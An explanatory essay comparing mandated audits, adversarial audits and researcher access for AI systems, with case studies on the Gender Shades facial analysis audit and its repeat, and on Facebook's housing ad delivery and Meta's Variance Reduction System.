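# Combining mandated audits, adversarial audits and researcher access in AI regulation

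## Three kinds of audit and what each is expected to do

An audit of an AI system systematically compares how the system behaves with a stated expectation, as part of holding someone to account. Outsiders examine AI systems in three main ways. In a mandated audit, a company hires an auditor because the law requires it. In an adversarial audit, journalists, campaigners or academics test a system uninvited, often against the company's wishes, to find a specific harm. Researcher access is a legal right for public-interest researchers to obtain data from a company or to test its systems. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online services, provides for both mandated audits and researcher access. Its strictest duties fall on platforms and search engines with over 45 million monthly EU users. New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023.

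### One hiring tool, examined three ways

Suppose a firm sells software that scores job applicants. An employer uploads a CV, the software returns a number from 0 to 100, and the employer interviews the people near the top. (The firm and all the figures are invented.)

A law requires the firm to commission a yearly audit, and the firm chooses and pays the auditing company. The auditors receive the scores of 200,000 past applicants and can question the engineers. They test, as the law prescribes, whether men and women, and people of different ethnic groups, reach the interview stage at similar rates, and find that they do. The firm receives the full report and posts a one-page summary on its website, which a few lawyers read.

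Meanwhile, a reporter has heard from people who were ill for a year or two and now cannot get an interview. With a disability charity, she writes 1,000 CVs, makes a copy of each with a two-year gap, and runs all 2,000 through a trial account. The gap lowers the score by eleven points on average. Her newspaper pays for the work and prints the results on the front page. The firm replies that her CVs were artificial and that real applicants with gaps differ in other ways too. She cannot check this because she has seen only the scores.

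A university team can check whether the penalty is real. Under another law, a public authority approves the team's project and orders the firm to hand over anonymised records of real applicants and the data it used to train the software. A research council funds the work. After a year and a half, the team reports that the penalty is real, but closer to six points than eleven, and traces it to past employers' decisions in the training data. Other academics read the article, and the regulator may read it too.

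The paid auditors correctly carried out the checks the law required, but those checks did not address the problem facing people with gaps in their CVs.

### Who counts as a third party

*Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by the auditor's relation to the company, using a scheme from Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a US research centre. In a first-party audit, the company's own staff examine its product. In a second-party audit, a contractor examines it, such as a big accounting firm or a specialist in bias testing. In a third-party audit, the auditor has no contract with the company and may be a researcher, journalist, campaign group or affected community. The hiring firm's paid auditor is therefore a second party, even though the law required the firm to hire one, while the reporter and the university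 team are third parties.

Many people use these terms differently. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, describe an older convention in which a "third party" is an ostensibly independent body engaged to do the audit. Their example is the non-profit that Facebook engaged in 2018 to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. Under that convention, the work of journalists and academics does not usually count as auditing. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) is stricter, and reserves "audit" for examinations with formal access and a definite outcome such as pass or fail. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for examining the leading AI developers, uses "third-party" for auditors who work under terms of engagement with the company. The DSA calls its yearly audits "independent", although the platform chooses the auditor.

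*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) describes a dispute over an audit's independence. Two academics, working as contractors, examined the code of pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, and tested it on deliberately biased data. Pymetrics marketed the result as a "third-party audit". Members of the research community in which the study was published objected in an open letter that pymetrics had funded the study and that several company employees were co-authors.

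The contract is the better dividing line, because readers can find out who chose and paid the auditor but have to judge whether the auditor is independent. The stricter definition has some merit, since nobody can rely on an examination as assurance if it has neither access nor an agreed standard. But that test would also disqualify many commercial audits. DRCF's *Algorithmic audit*, from a forum of UK regulators, describes a market that auditors can enter without any check on their quality, and in which it is unclear what standards they should follow.

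Regulators' own inspections are hard to classify in this scheme. Hartmann and colleagues count regulators as third parties because they have no contract with the company, but unlike a newspaper, a regulator with the right powers can compel evidence and impose penalties. Kak and West of the AI Now Institute cite the Australian competition authority's examination of the travel site Trivago. In that inspection and similar ones, officials checked whether the company had broken one clearly stated rule, and they weighed technical findings alongside other evidence such as executives' testimony. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) likewise treats testing as one part of an inspection that also covers company policies, internal processes and outcomes. However, there are few inspectors, and Raji and colleagues found that where regulators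 lack capacity, public inspections tend to start from a complaint or a sign of risk, either of which an adversarial audit can provide.

### What an auditor can see

How much an auditor can conclude depends on the access level, or how much of the system the auditor can examine. At the lowest level, auditors see only documents. Outside auditors of an algorithm at AMS, Austria's public employment service, had this level of access. Hartmann and colleagues think such audits can establish little, because auditors must work out how a whole system operates from documents whose accuracy they cannot verify.

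*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines the levels above that. With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and studies the outputs, as the reporter did with her CVs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities from which a language model picks its next word. White-box access covers the whole model. The auditor can see its weights (the numbers set by training), activations (the intermediate values computed for a given input) and gradients (which show how a small change would alter the output), and can train the model further. Separately, "outside-the-box" access covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, source code, documentation and the company's own test results.

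The case for deep access begins with the fact that a system accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can test. A black-box auditor has to guess which inputs will cause failures, and so misses rare ones. An auditor with access to the model's gradients can use them to search for inputs on which the model fails. Outputs also come from the whole system, so if a filter blocks offensive answers, a black-box auditor cannot tell whether the model behind it is sound. And a company that knows the test questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

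*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents black-box access as the minimum that any audit needs, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system, works regardless of the system's internal design, and shows how the system would behave in use.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because black-box testing is good at showing that a harm exists but poor at ruling one out. If the reporter's paired CVs score eleven points apart, the tool treats those CVs differently, however it works internally. If they score the same, she has learned little about the CVs she did not send. Rotterdam's welfare fraud model offers some evidence on how much the deeper levels add in practice.

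In hiring, even an auditor with complete access cannot determine whether the scores were right. That would require knowing how the rejected applicants would have done in the job, which nobody can know, as Hartmann and colleagues remark about the pymetrics audit.

### Methods of testing

Without white-box access, auditors have a handful of standard methods. The comparison below draws on the Ada Lovelace Institute, Hartmann and colleagues, and Panigutti's talk for the European Commission's research centre, *Algorithm Auditing* (2023).

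| Method | What the auditor does | What it can establish | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Reads policies, technical papers and the company's test reports | Whether the company followed a prescribed process | The auditor cannot verify the documents without other data |
| Scraping | Runs a program that copies what web pages display | How often certain content appears, and how results differ between search terms | It describes without explaining, may miss personalised content, and breaks when the page layout changes |
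| Sock-puppet accounts | Runs automated fake users with chosen traits | How the system treats one profile compared with another, under controlled conditions | Scripted accounts are a stand-in for people |
| Programming interface (API) | Sends queries through a channel that the company provides | Precise measurements on a large scale | The company decides what the channel carries and may close it |
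| Data donation | Asks real users to share what the system showed them | What actual people encounter | Recruiting is slow and costly, and volunteers may not resemble other users |

None of these lets the auditor change the system for some users and compare them with the rest. Such an experiment is the most direct way to show what a feature causes, but it requires full access.

Companies can also block most of these methods. Twitter and Reddit both raised the price of their interfaces, and platforms' terms of service often forbid scraping and fake accounts. AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, had to abandon a data-donation study of Instagram after Facebook invoked its terms. A journalist told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that the threat of US anti-hacking law "constantly hangs as a specter over the work we do". The AI Now Institute, like Hartmann and colleagues, therefore wants a safe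 harbour, a legal promise that good-faith auditors will not face lawsuits, prosecution or bans for testing.

### Reliability, accountability and public awareness

An audit can succeed in one respect and fail in another, so three yardsticks are needed to compare the cases.

An audit is reliable if its findings are right. Auditors can raise false alarms or miss real harms. There are also many measures of fairness, so a company and its critics can usually each find one that supports their case. Hartmann and colleagues worry less about the critics, because other researchers can quickly check a published claim. Those researchers can do so only if they can get the same access.

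Accountability is whether anyone had to answer for the findings or change something because of them. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, four in five of the auditors who responded had recommended changes that companies did not make, and 28 of 43 lacked a commitment from the company to fix problems within a set time.

Public awareness is whether people outside the company learned of the harm. The survey team asked 43 auditors for a link to their work. Four supplied audit results, and several of the others cited client confidentiality. Third-party audits have done far more to raise public awareness. In the best-known example, the news organisation ProPublica analysed a score that US courts used to predict reoffending and showed that it wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. Awareness may also increase accountability, since 89% of the survey's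 respondents agreed that companies do not act on ethical problems with AI unless they face public pressure. This figure reflects the opinions of 152 people, most of them in the United States and many with a professional interest in audits, but the claim is still worth testing against cases.

### Audit washing, audit capture and Wirecard

One danger of paying for an audit is audit washing, the use of a weak or narrow audit to make a system look safe or fair. HireVue, which sells candidate screening, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit it. Costanza-Chock and colleagues report that critics then accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and keeping the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement.

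Audit capture occurs when the audited company gains influence over its auditors through fees, the choice of auditor or control of information. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) raises the prospect of one accounting firm auditing both a platform's finances and its DSA compliance, and questions how readily PwC or EY would then publish a negative report on Meta's or Google's recommendation systems. Washing can also happen without capture, when honest auditors examine too narrow a question, as in the hiring firm's audit.

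Financial auditing is much older than AI auditing, but it also fails. Hartmann and colleagues single out the case of Wirecard, a German payments company. EY certified Wirecard's accounts until the summer of 2020, when it refused to certify those for 2019 (Knauth, 2026, *Bundesgerichtshof*). Days later, Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist, and it then filed for insolvency. Investigative journalists, who had no right to see the books, had exposed the fraud. Fortune (2020), citing the Financial Times, reported that EY may have failed for three years running to confirm that money supposedly in a Singapore bank account was there, a check that an auditor at a rival firm likened to first-day training.

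Hartmann and colleagues conclude from this that hard standards do not necessarily uncover harm. That seems slightly off target because, if the reports about Singapore are correct, the standard existed and the auditors did not apply it. The case does not prove capture either. The Irish Times (2023) reported that the German audit watchdog barred EY in 2023 from taking on new listed clients for two years, but reached no formal decision on whether the firm had acted with intent or negligence. Wirecard does show that legally required auditors who have access and are paid can certify a falsehood for years.

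Holding such an auditor accountable takes a long time. In October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to let investors pursue EY in their joint test case because the law on such cases does not cover their claims. The lower court had reasoned that Wirecard's managers, not EY, had published the false accounts. Investors can still sue EY for breach of its auditing duties.

### What each kind of audit should deliver

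Bogen (2025) describes a trade-off between independence and access in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk based on a review of hundreds of assessment efforts. People with no tie to a company can speak freely about it, but they often lack the access to examine it closely. Each kind of audit addresses this problem differently, and each comes with a hypothesis that the cases can support or refute.

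Mandated audits should give regular coverage and deep access. A law can require every company in a market to be audited every year, including those that reporters ignore, and can oblige them to open their records. There is already some reason to doubt that auditors will get deep access. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 58% of second-party auditors lacked access they needed to data or technical parts of the system, compared with 50% of third-party auditors. The groups were tiny (16 and 11 people), and New York's audit law had not yet taken effect, so the figures are only weak evidence.

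Adversarial audits would be expected to find harms that nobody else has asked about, because the auditors choose their own question. According to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, these auditors often represent the group that the system affects. The Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023) lists end users, members of affected communities, journalists and data scientists as possible auditors. It places the audit after the system is in use, so some people may be harmed before anyone measures the harm. Coverage is likely to be patchy, since it depends on who suspects a problem and has the money to investigate it. The company has no duty to reply to the findings.

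Researcher access should give depth without a paying client, and so avoid Bogen's trade-off. Under Article 40 of the DSA, a national authority can approve a "vetted researcher" to receive non-public data for one project on systemic risk, meaning a society-wide risk from a very large service, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act has no equivalent right. The AI Now Institute warns that companies may plead trade secrets or undue burden, which could leave the university team in the hiring example still waiting for its data. It also warns that a narrow definition of "researcher" can shut out journalists and campaigners, and that the work of finding harm passes from rich companies to poorly funded academics.

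## Facial analysis software: an uninvited audit and its repeat

Facial analysis software estimates traits such as a person's age or sex from a photograph. Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++, sold such programs to developers, who could build them into their own products. In spring 2017, two researchers tested one program from each company without being invited to. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) reported that the programs got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong in up to 34.7% of cases, and the sex of lighter-skinned men wrong in at most 0.8%.

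### The faces and the four groups

Earlier test sets were unlikely to reveal the problem. IJB-A, a benchmark from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contained 500 people, of whom about 22 were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their high share of women in parliament. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The three lightest types counted as "lighter" and the other three as "darker". Dividing both categories by sex gave four groups of roughly similar size.

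| Error rate, 2017 | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft could truthfully have called its program 93.7% accurate on these faces, but an overall figure weights each group by its size, so errors on smaller groups count for less. With the same error rates and IJB-A's mix of people, the overall error would have been only about 2%, instead of 6.3%. Splitting the results by sex alone or by skin type alone also understates the problem, because Microsoft's program failed on 10.7% of women and 12.9% of darker-skinned people, but on 20.8% of darker-skinned women.

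### Objections to the measurement

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so poor photographs might have caused the errors. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa separately, where the portraits were of good quality and the members of parliament had the widest range of skin types. Microsoft's program made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. The South African set included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the lack of errors for that group is weaker evidence, but the pattern matches the full set.

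The cause of the programs' errors is less certain. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that skin colour might not be the direct cause, and that face shape or ways of presenting as a man or woman might matter more. Hair length does not seem to explain the gap, since *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) found that it remained in photographs with the hair cropped out. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) cites work by Muthukumar that found skin type to have a minimal effect on the programs' decisions. These findings are relevant to repairing the software, but the women were misclassified whatever the cause. Auditors with only black-box access could not have determined that cause.

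Readers could also question the audit's independence, because Gebru worked for Microsoft Research, part of one of the companies tested, and Microsoft's program had the lowest overall error. Nothing suggests favouritism, the paper states her employer, and anyone could rebuild the test set from public portraits. Still, critics of the pymetrics audit objected to similar ties.

### The repeat audit

Buolamwini and Gebru borrowed a procedure from computer security, where researchers warn a company about a flaw before publishing it. On 19 December 2017, they sent the three companies the paper with the company names removed. On 9 February 2018, The New York Times covered the study and named the companies.

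Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing*. All three companies had released new versions by then, and the error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Overall errors had dropped too, so the companies had not improved results for darker-skinned women by doing worse on everybody else.

The repeat audit also covered two companies that the first had left out. Amazon's program failed on 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and the program from Kairos, a small face recognition company, failed on 22.5%. Neither program made any mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

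IBM had published a much lower error rate, 3.5% for darker-skinned women, from its own reconstruction of the test. It had counted only answers that its program gave with at least 99% confidence, whereas the auditors counted every answer. Both figures can be correct, because a developer who discards uncertain answers will get an error rate close to IBM's, and one who keeps every answer will get a rate close to the auditors'.

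### Did naming the companies cause the improvement?

The researchers chose which companies to audit, so the comparison between named and unnamed companies is not a randomized experiment. Buolamwini and Gebru picked the named companies partly for their market share. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the first audit. Kairos was meant to show how a company behaves without pressure from an audit, but it had already felt some of that pressure.

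A bigger problem is that nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their programs may have improved just as fast from a worse start. Their 2018 scores show that they were behind, but not how quickly they were improving. The fact that darker-skinned women gained most at the named companies is also weak evidence, because errors on lighter-skinned men were already close to zero and could barely fall further.

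Ordinary progress in the technology probably does not explain the whole improvement. According to the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, face recognition errors in NIST's tests have tended to halve every two years. At that pace, error rates for darker-skinned women would have fallen in fifteen months to about 22% for IBM and Face++ and about 13% for Microsoft. Face++ and Microsoft did far better than that, and IBM did somewhat better. The comparison is only suggestive, because face recognition is a different task from the one audited.

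The companies' own words are better evidence, since IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions. IBM took 66 days to update its software, while Microsoft and Face++ took 189 and 190. Buolamwini was able to present IBM's new results at the same conference as the original study, two weeks after the newspaper article. IBM must therefore have started work before the article appeared, so in its case the private warning, and perhaps the prospect of publicity, mattered more than the publicity itself.

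The audit very likely led IBM and Microsoft to fix this fault sooner than they would have otherwise. The evidence that it did the same for Face++ is mostly the timing. Nobody knows how much of the effect came from naming the companies publicly. Measuring that would have required testing a few more companies in 2017 without publishing their names.

Some of the improvement may also be limited to the faces in the test set. The auditors had not shared the set, but the paper contained enough detail for a company to rebuild it, as IBM did. A company could then tune its program to those 1,270 faces, and a repeat audit on the same faces would not reveal this.

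### What NIST had measured, and what it measured next

NIST tested commercial face software long before *Gender Shades*. In 2015 it reported that nine gender classification programs were 1.8% to 12.5% less accurate on women than on men. It used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, but Buolamwini and Gebru pointed out that none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. For face recognition, which compares photographs to identify people, NIST (2017) had already charted errors by country of birth and by age. The audit was therefore not the only reason for official interest in the subject. It was new in measuring skin type and sex together.

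By July 2019, NIST (2019) was reporting accuracy separately for Black women, Black men, white women and white men in police mugshots. Its large study followed in December and covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers. Rates of false negatives, in which the software fails to match two photographs of the same person, mostly differed between groups by a factor of less than three. False positives, in which it matches photographs of two different people, varied more widely. Their rates differed by factors of ten to more than a hundred and were highest among West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest among Eastern Europeans.

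NIST also examined one-to-many search, in which the software looks for one face in a large collection. No earlier study had measured demographic effects in this kind of search, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*. In searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, false positive rates were higher for Black women. Not every algorithm showed this difference, and the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate, according to the NIST summary reproduced by Price (2019) in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*.

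None of this repeated the *Gender Shades* test, because matching faces is a different task from classifying them by gender. A company that fixed its gender classifier in 2018 may have left its face matching unchanged.

### Amazon's objections, sales pauses and law

Amazon's best-documented dispute over method was about a separate uninvited test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group. The ACLU ran photographs of members of Congress through Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, which wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots of other people. People of colour were overrepresented among the 28. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Amazon objected that the ACLU had left the confidence threshold at its default of 80%, while Amazon's documentation recommended 99% for police work. Amazon also said that a mugshot collection in which people of colour were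 overrepresented would produce more false matches for them. The ACLU replied that a product with an inaccurate default setting and little guidance was dangerous in itself.

Amazon's point about the collection is fair and weakens the racial comparison. The ACLU has the better argument on the threshold, since an auditor who wants to know what users will experience should start with the settings users are given. Testing at both thresholds would have resolved most of the dispute.

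Other companies responded more readily. Microsoft set up an internal ethics committee in March 2018, and IBM published a set of principles in May. IBM also assembled a more varied collection of faces as a remedy, but this created a new harm because it used Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset.

In June 2020, during mass protests for racial equality in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to police until a federal law regulated the technology. More than two years had passed since the audit, and the protests were plainly the immediate cause. The audit supplied evidence that campaigners could cite. Amazon shareholders had already cited it in a letter asking the company to stop selling face recognition to police, as had Kamala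 Harris, then a senator, in letters to the FBI and two other federal agencies.

Some lawmakers acted before the companies did. San Francisco and Oakland banned city agencies from using face recognition in 2019, and members of Congress proposed federal bills in 2019 and 2020. Researchers also adopted the method. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, traces many later audits of this kind to *Gender Shades*, including one that found that five image-tagging systems performed worse on dark skin.

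### Error gaps in 2025 and 2026

Face recognition has become much more accurate, but large gaps between demographic groups remain. The Federation of American Scientists reports that among the ten best systems in NIST's March 2025 results, the false positive rate was on average about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men. In a June 2026 talk, *Face Recognition*, Grother, who runs such tests at NIST, showed that one algorithm falsely matched about one pair in 24,000 among men aged 20 to 35 from Eastern Europe, and one in 1,550 among men of the same age from West Africa.

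The gaps vary widely between products. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a one-to-many algorithm with about 200 times as many false alarms for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and another with no group's rate more than three times that of Eastern European women. Part of the gap for East Asian women comes from the collection NIST searched, which held over three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women and so gave the software more chances to find a wrong match. This imbalance could explain most of a threefold gap but very little of a 200-fold gap.

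These ratios call for some caution because photographs from different countries differ in cameras, lighting and label accuracy. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation that his company sees a gap of about 1.5 times between racial groups in practice, though he has a commercial interest in the matter. As overall error falls, the absolute difference between groups shrinks even if the ratio stays the same, and for unlocking a phone the remaining difference may hardly matter. It matters more when police search with blurred camera footage, because errors there are far more common. By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after a false match, mostly of Black people, although careless police work contributed to them.

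It is unclear whether the ratios are falling. Some developers have reduced theirs since 2018, while others' have grown. In age estimation, which is closer to the task in *Gender Shades*, the newest algorithms show smaller gaps, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

### The limits of an audit without legal power

Two researchers used a set of public photographs to find a serious fault that three large companies had either missed or not disclosed. All three reduced it within seven months. The researchers used the products as any developer would, so the companies had little ground to retaliate.

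The same approach limited what the auditors could examine. The audit did not cover Google because Google offered no public gender classifier in 2017. IBM later shut down its interface, so the audit could not be repeated on its program again. IBM and Microsoft both suggested that better training data explained their improvements, but no outsider could check this because neither company had to show its data to anyone.

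The companies also did not have to fix their software. IBM's new version still failed on one darker-skinned woman in six, and the auditors could only publish the figure. Federal regulators did issue a binding order in a separate case against a user of the technology, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. They barred it from using face recognition in its stores for five years, after the software had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. NIST cannot issue such orders, and companies choose whether to submit their algorithms to its tests.

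## Facebook's housing ads: from outside tests to a court-supervised audit

Facebook was less free than the makers of facial analysis software to ignore audits, because its housing ads fell under the Fair Housing Act of 1968. The act bans housing ads that express a preference by race, sex, religion or certain other traits, and the US government can sue to enforce it. Journalists tested Facebook's ad system in 2016, and academics did so in 2019. In 2022 the company, by then renamed Meta, settled with the US Justice Department. The settlement required Meta to change how it delivers housing ads and to let an outside firm check the results every four months.

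### ProPublica's ad

In October 2016, reporters at ProPublica bought an ad through Facebook's sales page. They put it in the housing categories, aimed it at people looking for a house, and excluded anyone with an "affinity" for African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic people. Facebook approved the ad 15 minutes later. In ProPublica's *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race*, the civil rights lawyer John Relman called the exclusions "massively illegal".

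Facebook answered that its policies forbade discrimination and that an "ethnic affinity" was not a race. It did not ask members for their race, and assigned affinities based on the pages and posts they had liked. This defence was weak, since Facebook itself listed the affinities under "Demographics". The test also had a weakness because, as ProPublica soon clarified, the ad was not for an actual home. The reporters had shown that Facebook would let a landlord exclude Black readers, but not how many landlords did so.

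Publishers could screen for such ads. After a successful lawsuit against The New York Times under the same Act in 1989, the newspaper agreed to review ads before accepting them. By 2016 its staff used software to reject phrases such as "whites only" and to flag coded ones such as "near churches".

Facebook responded quickly, saying by 11 November 2016 that advertisers could no longer use ethnicity to target or exclude people in ads for housing, jobs or credit, according to *Facebook tweaks race-based ad targeting policy* (2016). ProPublica (2017) reported that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which enforces the Act, also began examining Facebook's practices after the article appeared. However, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues noted in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) that advertisers could still exclude much the same people with options that Facebook had not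 banned.

### The 2019 settlement and HUD's charge

Several lawsuits followed ProPublica's reporting, and in March 2019 Facebook settled with the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups. It stopped advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code, and blocked other targeting options that seemed to relate to protected traits. Facebook also had to publish active housing ads in a searchable library, according to *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a report by Guidehouse, which later checked Meta's compliance. People could then look up ads that Facebook had not shown them.

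All of this dealt with targeting, in which an advertiser chooses who may see an ad. Facebook's software then selects which of those people will see it, a step called delivery.

HUD brought its own case against Facebook in late March 2019, covering ad delivery as well as targeting. Facebook replied that HUD had "no evidence" that the company's ad delivery system created discrimination. Ali and colleagues published the first version of their study on 3 April.

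### Separating Facebook's choices from the advertiser's

An ad's audience can be lopsided for reasons other than Facebook's software. More women than men may be online at a given hour, other advertisers may be bidding heavily for one group, or the advertiser's list may match more accounts in one group than in another. To control for these influences, Ali and colleagues ran sets of ads at the same time, with the same target audience and budget, and varied only the text, image and link. The other influences applied equally to every ad in a set, so a difference in who saw the ads had to come from how Facebook handled their content.

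Measuring race took more work, because Facebook tells advertisers the sex and region of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. North Carolina's voter records include race, so the researchers uploaded a list with 400,000 white voters from the Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham areas and 400,000 Black voters from other areas, including Charlotte and Greensboro. When Facebook reported that someone in Raleigh had seen the ad, the researchers could count that person as white. They then ran the housing ads again on a second list with the races swapped between the areas, in case people in Charlotte liked a certain ad more. The researchers could not classify the roughly 10% of the ads' audience who were outside these areas.

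The team advertised eleven kinds of job. In the most extreme cases, the ads reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs.

The housing ads varied less, with audiences that ranged from 51% to 72% Black and differed little by sex. Cheap houses for sale had the highest share of white viewers and luxury rentals the lowest, the opposite of what one would expect from crude assumptions about income. A neutral ad that linked to Google's home page also reached an audience that was about 72% Black. Compared with that ad, the skewed housing ads were those that reached proportionally fewer Black users, whereas using an even split as the baseline would have made the neutral ad itself look biased.

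### Two causes of the skew

One cause was price. The researchers ran the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The cheapest runs reached audiences that were over 55% male, and the most expensive reached audiences that were under 45% male. Advertisers probably compete harder for women, so an ad with a small budget loses more of the auctions to reach them.

The other cause was Facebook's prediction of who would find an ad relevant. The researchers took pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the image. When the ads were shown to adults across the United States, the audience was about 60% male for the "male" squares and about 45% male for the "female" squares. Viewers could not have caused this difference, because they could not tell the squares apart. Facebook's software must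 have classified the pictures and chosen the audience accordingly.

This also weakened one of Facebook's legal arguments. US law largely shields websites from liability for what other people publish on them, and Facebook had told a court that its advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". Ali and colleagues called that claim misleading. They also warned that limits on targeting could make delivery matter more, since an advertiser who has to choose a broad audience gives Facebook more say over who in it sees the ad.

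The researchers spent just over $8,500 on ads and tested only ads they had written. The study could not show how real landlords' ads fared or which detail of a housing ad caused the skew, and the researchers did not claim that every skew was illegal. They corrected their initial figure of 40–50% for the share of viewers outside their regions and, at Facebook's request, relabelled their charts to make clear that race was an estimate. Neither change affected the main finding. Within four years, Meta (2023) conceded that even without the banned targeting options, people's interests and activity "could affect how ads are distributed to different demographic groups".

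### The Justice Department's settlement

Facebook chose to have HUD's charge heard in federal court, so HUD passed the case to the Justice Department. On 21 June 2022 the department filed a lawsuit and announced a settlement, which the court approved on 27 June. The department alleged that Meta let advertisers target housing ads by protected traits, and that both its tool for finding people similar to an advertiser's existing customers and its ad delivery system took those traits into account. It was the department's first case against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act.

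Meta denied wrongdoing and paid $115,054, the highest civil penalty the Act allowed, as Reuters (2022) reported. The sum was trivial for a company of Meta's size, but the other terms mattered more. Meta had to stop using the similar-customers tool for housing ads and build a new delivery system by the end of 2022. If the department found the new system inadequate, the settlement would end and the lawsuit would go ahead.

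The first allegation matches what ProPublica had shown, and HUD had started looking into Facebook after that article. Outside evidence also supported the second allegation. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier independent audit that found persistent bias in the similar-customers tool despite the 2019 settlement.

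The influence of the delivery study is harder to judge. HUD accused Facebook over ad delivery before the study came out, so the accusation did not depend on it. The Justice Department credited HUD's investigation when it announced the settlement and did not mention the academics. They had at least published the kind of evidence that Facebook had said was missing. But they could not have obtained a change to the delivery system themselves, because that took a government department that could sue.

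### What "variance" compares

Meta's new system, the Variance Reduction System, compares the eligible audience for each housing ad with the actual audience. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's services in the past 30 days. The actual audience is the people in that group who saw the housing ad.

The comparison uses views (the industry calls them impressions) instead of people. Someone who saw 900 ads in the past month therefore counts three times as much towards the eligible audience as someone who saw 300. For each racial group, or each sex, Meta works out the group's share of the eligible audience's views and its share of the ad's views. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

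variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − actual share|

Suppose a letting agent advertises a flat, and the ad gets 2,000 views. (The figures are invented.)

| Group | Share of eligible audience's views | Share of this ad's views | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Hispanic | 18% | 13% | 5 points |
| African American | 14% | 9% | 5 points |
| Other | 8% | 8% | 0 points |

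The differences add up to 20 points, so the variance is 10%. To match the eligible audience, Meta would have had to move 200 of the 2,000 views from white users to Hispanic and African American users. The formula halves the sum because each of those views would otherwise count twice, once for the group that has too many and once for a group that has too few.

The measure corrects for delivery but not for targeting. If the agent advertises only in a mostly white town, an ad seen almost entirely by white people can have a variance of zero.

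### How the system changes delivery

Each time Meta has space to show someone an ad, it holds an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that person. Each ad's total is its bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the person will respond, plus a score for the ad's quality, and the ad with the highest total wins. Meta normally sets the bids itself, within the advertiser's budget.

The Variance Reduction System adds a multiplier to the bid. While a housing ad is running, Meta repeatedly measures its variance. A machine learning model then raises or lowers the bid for each potential viewer, whichever is more likely to bring the actual audience closer to the eligible one. If an ad is reaching too few women, for example, the system will tend to bid more for the kinds of users who are likely to be women.

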